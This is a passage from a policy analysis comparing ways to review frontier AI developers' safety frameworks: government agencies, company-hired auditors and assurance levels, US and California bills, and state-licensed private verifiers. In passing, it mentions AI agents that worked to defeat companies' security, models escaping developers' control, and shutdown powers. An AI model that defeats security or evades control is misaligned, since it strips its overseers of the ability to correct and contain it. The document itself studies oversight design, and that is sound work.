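Stein and colleagues estimate that an agency in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States could need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen people gathering evidence on a single threat. Many would have to be technical specialists, who make up more than 70 percent of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration. They scaled the staff of other regulators to the American generative AI industry, which was worth $25 billion in 2024. They call the estimate a rough first approximation, and the industry has grown a great deal since.

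A separate calculation gives a similar answer. If five developers each released a major model about every 110 days, the interval that Gomez and colleagues reported, an agency would face about 17 releases a year. A team with twelve people on each of ARI's five risks would need 60 people, and if each review took six weeks, it could finish between eight and nine a year. Two teams, or 120 people, would barely keep up, even if the releases were evenly spaced. That total excludes managers and the people who read frameworks. It would be a small staff for a federal regulator but a large one compared with CAISI's in 2025.

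Paying these specialists may be harder than finding posts for them. Khan estimates that a draft House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Employing 120 specialists at $400,000 each would use about half of that. If the agency had to spend $1 million on each to compete with the developers, they would cost more than its whole budget. Khan expects expert staff to be a tighter constraint than computing power, because testing a model takes little computing power compared with training one. OpenAI's plan would give CAISI special powers to hire quickly and pay competitively, but Khan doubts that this would close the pay gap with industry. Because the best candidates will often come from the developers, she would also add rules on conflicts of interest and on moving between the agency and the developers.

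Britain is the best evidence that a government can recruit for this work. UK AISI has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, far less than a leading developer may pay, and has still attracted senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. New York has been slower. Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee on September 21, 2026, about three months before the RAISE Act takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Other states and countries may not be able to copy Britain, because they would all be recruiting from the same small group of specialists.

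### What extra inspections achieved in Gujarat

Even an agency with plenty of inspectors may not change companies' behavior much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) describes an experiment in which the environmental regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India, doubled the rate of inspections for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. Those plants complied with pollution limits only slightly more often than the others.

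The explanation seems to be which plants were inspected. The regulator normally concentrated on plants it suspected, so half the plants received less than one visit a year while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The experiment assigned the extra visits at random, and inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on them. Duflo and her co-authors used the results to model the regulator's choices, and estimated that its own targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would have cut emissions further.

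An AI agency watching five companies, rather than hundreds of plants, would still have to choose which models, risks and internal uses to examine closely. The experiment suggests that inspectors should have some freedom in that choice and good information to guide it. ARI's blueprint allows for this by letting incident reports and whistleblowers trigger an extra examination. Gujarat's inspectors had a large advantage over AI reviewers, however, because they could measure a plant's emissions and compare them with a legal limit. Without an equivalent limit for AI, extra reviewers could find plenty to criticise in a framework and still be unable to establish that it had failed.

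### Speed and political control

Defenders of company-led review argue, with some evidence, that official standards will soon be out of date. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 but could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later the United States still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. Defining a "critical safety incident" for AI could take as long.

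Some of this delay has a purpose. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and give reasons for the final version, which makes it harder for one well-informed company to rewrite the rule in private. A slow standard also does less damage if it sets only a minimum. Oxbow's engineers could still strengthen their filter the day they found the fault, and only careless competitors would need a new rule to make them do the same. Waiting for that rule could still leave the public exposed for months, so ARI would have examiners report any imminent danger that the standards had missed.

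Political control is a more serious objection, because the government that makes an agency accountable can also ignore it. This has already happened to CAISI. In February 2025, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, Reuters reported that the government was leaving the institute's technical staff out of the American delegation to an AI summit in Paris. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute, dropping the word "safety". The White House Accord of September 2026 gave CAISI no supervisory role. Voluntary testing agreements can survive this treatment, but an agency that depends on the administration's goodwill is a weak check on companies the administration wants to support.

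An administration can also intervene too freely. ARI claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models using criteria it hasn't specified. ARI is campaigning for a new law, so it has a reason to stress the problem. But if the claim is right, developers can't know what they must do to satisfy the government. ARI proposes writing the regulator's duties into a statute, limiting emergency powers to named senior officials and letting courts review their actions.

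A statute would help, but it wouldn't make an agency independent of politics. UK AISI has no statute of its own, and in 2025 ministers changed "safety" to "security" in its name and said it would not focus on bias or free speech. The AI Office has firmer protection, because removing its duties would take new EU legislation. But its officials work for the European Commission, which decides how many of them to assign to frontier models and how hard to press a developer that resists.

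## The case for independent auditors hired by the company

A government agency can review safety plans only as well as its budget, pay scales and political leaders allow. Review by independent auditors would depend less on any one government. Each developer would hire an outside organisation to examine its records and report a conclusion, much as listed companies do with their accounts.

The main reason to hire independent auditors is that they can check information that developers have good grounds for keeping secret. Oxbow can't publish the records of attacks on its filter, because they would teach people how to get past it. Readers of Oxbow's framework therefore can't find out whether the attacks lasted a month or four days. An auditor could read the records under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the answer. Customers, insurers, investors and officials could then rely on that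 answer without each inspecting the company.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for an industry of independent auditors. They argue that an auditor who works for several developers, unlike a company's internal team, can notice when one developer has solved a problem that another still has. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, so they have a professional interest in the idea.

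Audits could also ease the worry about competitors that led Anthropic to loosen its policy. If credible published audits showed that Oxbow's rivals were keeping their commitments, Oxbow would have less reason to abandon its own. But the rivals would have to hire auditors too, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear the cost while the riskiest go unexamined.

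Private audit firms can also hire specialists faster than a government can, because they can match the salaries developers pay, skip civil service procedures and bring in a subcontractor for a single job. However, they recruit from the same small group of people as government agencies do, so private auditing doesn't increase the number of specialists.

Brundage and colleagues add that leaving audits to private firms keeps the government from holding all the power over AI oversight. That concern is reasonable after what happened to CAISI. They would still have governments set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, accredit or supervise the firms, and punish negligent audits.

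### One review from engagement to published summary

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed design for a compliance review in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Many of them work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Their design is for reviews that companies commission voluntarily. Oxbow's revised plan, which promises a month of attacks on the filter before any release, can show how such a review would work.

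Oxbow first has to choose a reviewer. Homewood and colleagues compare accounting firms, AI evaluation firms, management consultants, AI audit firms, security auditors and law firms. They don't rate any of the six highly on both AI expertise and experience of compliance reviews. The four largest accounting firms, the Big Four, check compliance for a living but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR understand frontier AI but have little experience of compliance reviews. Oxbow therefore hires a Big Four firm, which takes on an evaluation firm as a subcontractor. It could hire the two separately, but then its staff might not know which firm was responsible for what.

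Before the reviewers arrive, Oxbow appoints someone to deal with them and checks its own compliance, so that it can fix simple problems first. It also turns its promises into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can test. The promise of a month of attacks might become three controls:

- the specialists get access to the filter at least 30 days before release;
- they keep that access for the whole period;
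- the executive receives their report before signing the release.

Oxbow could skip this step and have the reviewers grade each promise as written in the framework. That is cheaper and makes the results easier for outsiders to follow, but the reviewers would have to guess what counts as keeping a vague promise. A third method is to score how well developed each of the company's processes is, usually on a five-level scale. Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

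Controls make a review more precise, but a company that designs its own controls can choose easy ones. If Oxbow's only control were a signed contract with the specialists, it would pass the review no matter how briefly they worked.

The reviewers can draw on four kinds of evidence:

- Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show which executive has to sign a release.
- Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show whether the executive signed and what the specialists had reported by then.
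- Operational sources, such as staff interviews and watching people work, can reveal that the specialists had only four days and why.
- Technical sources, such as system logs and the reviewers' own tests, show when the specialists' access began and ended, and whether the filter performs as Oxbow claims.

Giving reviewers more kinds of evidence makes their findings more reliable but exposes more secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Oxbow can reduce this risk by recording which files the reviewers open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

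Employees may also withhold information because they fear retaliation or stand to gain from a successful launch. Private interviews and whistleblower protections can help. But some employees tell reviewers about problems they have kept from their managers.

The reviewers test a random sample of the controls, which includes the one on access. The records show four days instead of the required 30. The reviewers report that Oxbow has broken its commitment and note anything they couldn't establish.

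Oxbow then decides what to disclose. It could publish nothing, announce only that a review took place, or release a summary or a detailed report with its planned corrections. A summary is more credible if the reviewers write it, because a company might leave out the worst findings.

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three versions of a review, each more demanding than the last:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
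| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm with an evaluation firm | Big Four firm with several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Rating | Grade the framework as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| Disclosure | Announce that a review took place | Publish the overall result and share a summary privately | Publish the summary and share details privately |
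| If the company fails | No delay | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly |

In the minimalist version, the reviewers would probably miss the four-day test, because it is unlikely to appear in organisation charts or board minutes. Oxbow could still announce that one of the world's largest accounting firms had reviewed its compliance. Homewood and colleagues think a leading company could achieve either the minimalist or the more ambitious version in its first review. The minimalist one might be useful practice, but it would give the public almost no reason to trust Oxbow.

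Even the comprehensive version leaves the company in control of the consequences. Oxbow would decide in advance which failures should delay a release, and could decide afterwards which findings to accept. The paper's evidence that reviews improve compliance also comes from outside AI, including research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. This evidence makes a benefit plausible but doesn't show how large it would be at a company racing to release its next model.

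### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that are broader than a compliance review. The audits would cover developers whose models are no more than about a year behind the most capable ones, and would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. This range is much wider than the catastrophic risks in California's SB 53.

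For each risk, the auditor would verify the company's claims and then compare its practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and the best practice in the industry. The last comparison is closer to adequacy review than to compliance review, but it could mislead if the whole industry is weak, as Stelling and colleagues' low scores suggest. An auditor could truthfully report that Oxbow's filter was as good as any in the industry even if a persistent user could still get past it.

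Brundage and colleagues insist that auditors examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part of it can give a false picture of the rest. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines Oxbow's public chatbot but not a more capable model that its researchers use internally.
- Oxbow changes a filter setting after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the product that customers use.
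- A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window behaves differently once Oxbow connects it to tools that let it act over many steps.
- Oxbow protects its public service well but stores the model itself carelessly, and a thief who copies the model can run it without any filter.

The auditor would therefore look at Oxbow's computing hardware and management as well as its models. Records of computer use could reveal a large training run that nobody had mentioned. Interviews could show who wrote a safety report and whether that person was under pressure to finish it before a launch.

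Risk coverage and the whole-company view are two of the paper's eight design principles, and levels of assurance are a third. The other five concern how auditors work:

- Access: auditors see confidential information in proportion to the assurance they are giving, under arrangements that protect it.
- Continuous monitoring: a finding states the conditions on which it depends and lapses when they change.
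- Independence: auditors have the necessary expertise and are free of commercial and political influence, which requires rules on their fees and on moving between jobs.
- Rigour: auditors follow a standard process but choose their own tests, and the company can correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.
- Clarity: reports have a standard structure, with a redacted version for the public and a full one for the board and sometimes for regulators.

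These principles would fix several faults in Oxbow's commissioned review. Auditors would choose their own tests, so Oxbow couldn't pass by writing easy controls, and a clean report would lapse if Oxbow later weakened the filter. But Brundage and colleagues describe this as a long-term vision and acknowledge that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not exist when they wrote.

### What an auditor can conclude at each level

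A clean financial audit report doesn't promise that there was no fraud, though readers often assume it does. To avoid the same misunderstanding, Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to state which of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) each audit provides. The levels describe how much confidence a reader can place in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that Oxbow's safeguards were very poor.

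An AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit usually takes a few weeks to a few months and focuses on one AI system. The auditor can test several versions of the model, read the reasoning it writes out before answering, and switch off the filters. Information about the company comes mostly from documents, written statements and a few interviews. The auditor can conclude that the system performed as Oxbow described, assuming Oxbow's information was accurate. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage as one of the first audits at this level.

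An AAL-2 audit, which gives moderate assurance, takes months or longer and also covers how the company manages risk. The auditor sees unredacted internal safety documents, samples of training and testing logs, and records of how the company made its decisions. The auditor also repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. The auditor could compare Oxbow's rules with what its staff did, and would have a good chance of finding the four-day test. But if someone at Oxbow had falsified the records, the auditor might well believe them.

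At AAL-3 (high assurance), the auditor reviews the company over several years, with full access to the inner workings of every model and the authority to examine anything that causes concern. The auditor can catch subtler mistakes and begin to address deliberate deception, but to do so would need records of computing use that the company can't secretly alter.

At AAL-4 (very high assurance), continuous checks would let the auditor rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues compare this to the confidence a treaty would require, where each side has to assume the other might cheat.

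They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of that year if somebody invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, so even a good audit at the levels they recommend for now would be much better at finding a careless developer than a dishonest one. The White House Accord doesn't set a level of assurance, so two signatories could both hire auditors as promised and get audits of very different value.

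### What legislators have asked auditors to judge

American legislators have tried several versions of a mandatory audit, mostly of compliance:

| Law or bill | Audit | What the auditor judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Yearly from 2026 | Compliance with the bill, which would have involved some judgement of adequacy |
| California SB 53, in force | None, though an earlier draft had yearly audits from 2030 | Compliance, in the draft |
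| Illinois SB 315, in effect from January 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Compliance |
| New York bill on third-party verification, pending | Verification by an outside party that the developer engages | Compliance |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, pending | Yearly, by an auditor that the developer hires | Compliance |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, for the largest developers only | At least every six months, by a verifier that the government licenses | Adequacy |

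Under SB 1047, auditors would have checked whether a developer had met the bill's requirements, not only whether it had followed its own plan. One requirement was a safety plan that, if followed, would amount to reasonable care against catastrophic harm. An auditor would therefore have had to consider whether Oxbow's easily beaten filter was reasonable, and could have failed the plan even if Oxbow had followed it perfectly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because it selected models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

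SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, dropped the general duty of reasonable care and instead required developers to publish their safety plans. An earlier draft kept a yearly audit, starting in 2030, of whether developers had substantially followed those plans, but legislators removed it before passing the bill.

Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, but only for compliance. A New York State Assembly bill would add third-party verification to the state's existing law, and the verifier would check whether the developer complies with its own framework. Such audits would still reward developers for keeping their plans vague.

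Congress has come closest to having different reviewers judge compliance and adequacy. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have had one licensed verifier judge both twice a year. The following month, the sponsors moved these provisions to a separate bill, H.R. 9925. That bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would instead require every large developer, defined by its revenue and AI spending, to hire an auditor each year to check compliance. The very largest would also need a licensed verifier to judge adequacy.

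The compliance auditor would need demonstrated competence, including access to people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Oxbow would have to provide all the records, staff and systems that the auditor reasonably needed, but could insist that the auditor read sensitive documents on its premises and take no copies. The report would cover:

- whether Oxbow had substantially complied with its framework;
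- any material departures from it, and Oxbow's reasons for them;
- whether the senior staff responsible for the framework had enough authority;
- how the auditor had worked and what information the auditor had seen.

Oxbow would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the auditor discovered the four-day test, the public would learn of a serious breach unless Oxbow could justify redacting it. Breaking the framework would itself violate the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of violation. Under a voluntary review, Oxbow could keep the finding private and release the model anyway.

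Although the Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for frameworks, the bill's yearly auditor would only check whether a developer followed its own framework. A developer big enough to need an auditor but too small to need a licensed verifier would have no outside reviewer responsible for deciding whether its framework was strong enough.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. It began with unusually balanced support, with three sponsors from each party listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and OpenAI supports the bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By then Trahan was rewriting the bill, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and she might go ahead without him,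 which is more realistic now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress.

Trahan's version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The reported outline doesn't specify whether those audits would judge compliance or adequacy. An auditor judging only compliance would check that Oxbow followed its own rules for letting a model do research, without assessing whether those rules were adequate to keep the model under control.

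The original bill would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements for frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill targets, so Illinois's audit requirement might be overridden before the first audit in 2028. Trahan's rewrite would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

### Auditing without an agreed standard

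The main objection to all these proposals is that auditors need standards to audit against. Financial auditors have accounting rules that took decades to develop, and nothing comparable exists for frontier AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors must follow "generally accepted" auditing approaches, but hardly any exist for AI safety plans.

One early attempt to fill part of this gap is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a recently formed group of organisations that evaluate AI. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' access, their independence from the developer, and their openness about how they worked. If Oxbow's evaluators met the standard, readers would have more reason to believe that Oxbow hadn't withheld important evidence from the evaluators or rewritten their conclusions. But AEF-1 doesn't specify what a safety plan has to achieve, so evaluators could meet it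 while reviewing a useless plan.

Brundage and colleagues agree that audits need meaningful standards, but say auditors can begin with existing material, including a company's factual claims, its own policies, the law and the better practices of its competitors. Experience from those audits would then improve the standards. They also propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw the accreditation of firms that did poor work.

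Homewood and colleagues propose a more modest remedy for vague plans. Reviewers would list every commitment too unclear to check, and the company would make each one more precise before the next review. Anthropic's policy, for example, stated that the company "may" seek outside expert opinion before its final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards. If the policy specified when Anthropic had to seek that opinion, a reviewer could check whether it had.

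These replies are convincing about compliance. Auditors can establish that four days is less than a month without an international standard, and if they repeatedly report that a promise is too vague to check, they could embarrass the company into improving it.

The case for company-hired auditors is much weaker when they must judge whether a plan is adequate. A more precise plan can still be a weak one, and the auditor would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. If Oxbow hires the auditor, it has indirectly chosen who decides how much danger the public should accept. The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this problem by leaving judgments of adequacy to licensed verifiers, but its test is only whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could apply that test to Oxbow's filter and disagree, because there is no accepted way to weigh a small chance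 of a catastrophe against millions of useful answers.

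## The case for state-licensed private verifiers and multi-stakeholder bodies

In a regulatory market, the government would decide how much risk is acceptable, and private firms would do most of the remaining work. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies legal systems for AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the idea in 2023 and have since updated it. The government would set the outcomes that AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to secure those outcomes. Each company would choose a licensed regulator, pay it and follow its rules.

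State licensing of private verifiers is meant to combine the strengths of the other arrangements. Elected officials would decide how safe the public should be, and specialists on private-sector salaries would work out how to achieve that level of safety.

### How a regulatory market would work

Suppose a state requires that a persistent user with no laboratory training have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting useful help with a biological weapon from any model. It licenses two verifiers, Alder and Birch. Alder requires its clients to build a filter that withstands thousands of automated attacks. Birch requires its clients to link each user's requests over time and suspend anyone who keeps rewording a dangerous question. The developer Oxbow compares the verifiers' fees and how long each would likely delay its next release, and picks Birch.

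Competition is supposed to make that choice good for the public as well as for Oxbow. If Birch can achieve the required outcome in one week and Alder needs six, Birch will win clients and Alder will have to improve its methods. Birch can also change its tests as soon as somebody finds a way around them, without waiting for a legislature. Academics and civil society experts who supported an early version of California's SB 813 similarly argued that independent experts could keep up with a technology that changes too fast for traditional agencies.

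The licence is supposed to stop Birch from speeding up its reviews by making them less thorough. If Birch's clients fell short of the required outcome, the state could revoke its licence, and Birch would lose all its income. Hadfield and Clark would also let a private regulator penalise its clients. Without that power, Birch's only serious threat to Oxbow would be to drop it as a client, which would mean losing its fees. The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that a rival proposal from Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, omits these penalties.

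As a private regulator, Birch would have more power than the auditors that Homewood and colleagues describe, because it could tell Oxbow that its promises were too weak. Birch would do both adequacy review and compliance review, and would also write the technical part of the standard.

Under Hadfield and Clark's 2023 proposal, governments would require companies to buy a private regulator's services. Fathom would let developers choose whether to take part and give participants some protection from lawsuits. An optional scheme is probably easier to get through a legislature, but the developers with the weakest safeguards have the most reason to stay out.

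### How SB 813 changed

California has come closest to trying the idea. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, went through three main designs before Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026:

| | Attorney General version (March 2025) | Commission version | Enacted law (September 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves the verifiers | Attorney General | A new state commission | Government Operations Agency |
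| Who writes the standard | Each verifier, in its own plan | The commission | Verifiers propose their methods, and the agency writes criteria for approving verifiers |
| Membership | Verifiers report on their own boards and on civil society's part in their work | The bill sets the commission's membership | No rule for verifiers' boards, but companies' engineers and safety experts must be in the working groups |
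| Independence | Attorney General considers it, and verifiers audit themselves | Left to the commission's criteria | Verifiers must be free of the client's control, and their pay can't depend on the result |

In the Attorney General version, the private bodies were multistakeholder regulatory organizations, or MROs. An applicant would submit a plan for auditing AI models and dealing with risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control. If the Attorney General approved the plan, the MRO could certify models for three years before applying again. Developers had a strong reason to seek a certificate, because it would have protected them from most injury lawsuits.

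This was only half of a regulatory market, because the state would license the regulators without setting a clear outcome. The Attorney General had to decide whether an MRO's plan "ensures acceptable mitigation of risk", but the bill didn't define "acceptable" and didn't let the Attorney General modify the plan. If Birch had proposed a limit of 1 in 100 and Alder 1 in 10,000, the state could have approved both, and Oxbow could have picked the easier one.

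The safeguards for independence were also weak. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, noted that the Attorney General had to consider an applicant's independence from the AI industry but had no threshold to apply. Each MRO would audit its own board, funding and resources every year. Although MROs were called "multistakeholder", their main duty to outside groups was to cover civil society's representation in this self-audit.

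Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify. Because the Attorney General had to approve at least one applicant, Fathom could have ended up with a licence and very few competitors. Consumer and children's advocates objected that the bill gave public authority to private bodies. Business groups worried instead that MROs would exclude industry people who understood how AI companies test their models. McNerney agreed to amendments under which the Attorney General would write minimum requirements for the plans and conflict-of-interest rules covering MROs' directors, donors and income from certification.

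The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that later amendments moved the job to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. The amendments also dropped the legal protection for developers and renamed the private bodies independent verification organizations, or IVOs. At first the commission would only have approved IVOs, and each IVO would still have carried out its own plan. A later draft had the commission write standards itself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said these would include minimum standards, based on existing legal requirements, and advanced standards for systems that went substantially further. It called IVOs "effectively super-auditors" because they would be qualified to judge systems against the advanced standards.

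That draft came closer than any other version to giving California a public standard of adequacy, but legislators removed the commission before passing the bill. The enacted law gives a smaller version of the commission's job to the Government Operations Agency. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish criteria for approving IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Each applicant will propose its own tests and methods, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, employs enough experts, manages its conflicts of interest and can reach conclusions without interference from the company it assesses.

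The law leaves out two important parts of a regulatory market. California still hasn't set an outcome that an IVO must secure. The Attorney General could have revoked an MRO's approval if a model it had certified caused significant harm, but the new law doesn't list such harm as a ground for suspension. The listed grounds concern the verifier's conduct, such as misleading the agency, keeping poor records or having a conflict of interest. An IVO could follow all these rules and still approve Oxbow's original filter.

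As enacted, SB 813 also doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. The main benefit of hiring one is that a court may consider the audit in a lawsuit, though the audit won't decide the case. The law defines an IVO by its ability to assess AI systems and models. It gives IVOs no specific duty to judge safety frameworks, and it makes no one else responsible for reviewing whether those frameworks are adequate.

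### The auditor registry and the executive order

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote to regulate AI auditors more generally. From January 1, 2029, auditors in California will have to register with the Government Operations Agency before they offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit, meaning an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a check on whether Oxbow had kept its promise of a month of attacks would probably count as a covered audit.

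To register, auditors give the agency their business details, any accreditations, a list of the laws they audit against, and a written procedure that refers to recognised auditing standards. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Each report must cover what the auditor examined and found, and how the company could fix any problems. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes these requirements as the mandatory tier of a two-tier system, with IVO status as a voluntary tier above it.

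Registration should help the state learn who does these audits and how they claim to do them. Registration is much weaker evidence of competence than IVO status, which requires an organisation to demonstrate expertise. An auditor could submit a sensible procedure and still have no one who knows how to attack a filter.

Bauer-Kahan argued for the laws by saying that the industry shouldn't "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, despite that headline. Oxbow can still assess its own work, as long as it doesn't hire an unregistered auditor to help.

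Newsom moved to strengthen the system almost immediately. On September 18 he signed an executive order that brought some of the deadlines in both laws forward by about a year. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to create biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security. It also convened experts to recommend changes to state law within two months. As Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) describes the order, the experts were to consider whether the state should:

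- place an IVO inside each frontier company to carry out regular audits and evaluations;
- have safety frameworks and risk assessments verified under standards that an IVO considers adequate;
- make companies build an emergency shutoff for their models and have an IVO check that it works;
- count a loss of control over an AI system as a critical safety incident.

IVOs that verified frameworks would be directly involved in reviewing safety plans. But if an IVO also decided which standards were adequate, a private organisation would be choosing how much risk Californians should accept. This was the main fault in the Attorney General version of SB 813, and the experts' eventual recommendations avoided it.

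### What the November report would add

California released those recommendations on November 18, 2026, in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Government Operations Agency prepared the report with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Hadfield. Its recommendations are much closer to a regulatory market than SB 813, and they would make participation mandatory.

The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. Developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification while training, developing and deploying their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the state's standards into tests, keep assessing the models and give regulators their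 unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

For example, the state could set the 1 in 10,000 limit, and an IVO could turn it into a test in which attackers reword each dangerous request hundreds of times. The IVO would run that test during training and before release, and check the filter again whenever Oxbow changed it. If the filter failed, the regulator would see the full results even if Oxbow wanted to keep them private.

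The value of this system would depend on how specific the baseline was. A standard that required "appropriate safeguards" would let each IVO decide what was appropriate, and Oxbow would again have a reason to prefer the most lenient IVO. A numerical limit would give IVOs less discretion, but the agency would have to defend the number, and IVOs would need a reliable way to measure risks as small as the limit.

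CalMatters reports that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical expertise. The report recommends that California consider having officials assign evaluations to IVOs, instead of letting companies choose their own reviewers. It also proposes an emergency power to order shutdowns, limits on the use of AI to design AI, and shortening the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

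None of this is binding, and most of it would need new legislation, which lawmakers could introduce from December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he didn't mention licensed verifiers in the statement CalMatters quoted. Congress could override the part of the plan most relevant here by passing the original FRONTIER Act.

### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

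Scholl thinks competition would make private verifiers worse. If Alder and Birch both meet the government's minimum rules, he expects Oxbow to choose whichever is faster and cheaper. A verifier that spent an extra month looking for dangers would lose clients to one that didn't. Scholl compares this with the credit-rating agencies that banks paid to rate packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis.

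Customers might not correct the problem. Scholl points out that people who buy a building usually want strict fire rules because they don't want it to burn down. But a business that buys access to Oxbow's model may prefer fewer safeguards, because safeguards can interfere with useful features and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

In its 2025 analysis of SB 813, the Senate Judiciary Committee raised the same worry, warning of a "race to the bottom" among MROs. At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR said auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them.

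Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, proposes that the government define the standards and IVOs establish whether models meet them. He thinks this would "insulate the facts" from political choices. His argument has some force, because an administration that wanted to protect a favoured company might find it harder to suppress findings from several private verifiers than from one public office.

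Scholl doubts that the facts would be so well protected, noting that vaccines are safe but have still become a political issue. A government that controls licences could also threaten a verifier whose findings it disliked. Freedman's argument addresses political pressure better than commercial pressure. Birch could be free of the governor's influence and still go easy on Oxbow to keep it as a client.

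Hadfield and Clark rely on licensing to counter commercial pressure on verifiers. They argue that a lenient verifier would produce worse outcomes, and the government would eventually remove it from the market. This could work well for self-driving cars, because crashes are common enough for officials to compare verifiers' records, but it is much less convincing for catastrophes. Suppose each client of one verifier, Birch, has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, while each client of another, Alder, has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If both verifiers have two clients for three years and the risks are independent, Birch has a 0.99⁶, or about 94 percent, chance of keeping a clean record, and Alder has about a 99 percent chance. Both records would probably be clean, so the state couldn't tell from them that Birch's clients are ten times as dangerous.

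The state would have to judge verifiers by their methods, tests and any near misses. This would take technical staff, although checking a few verifiers might need fewer people than reviewing every model.

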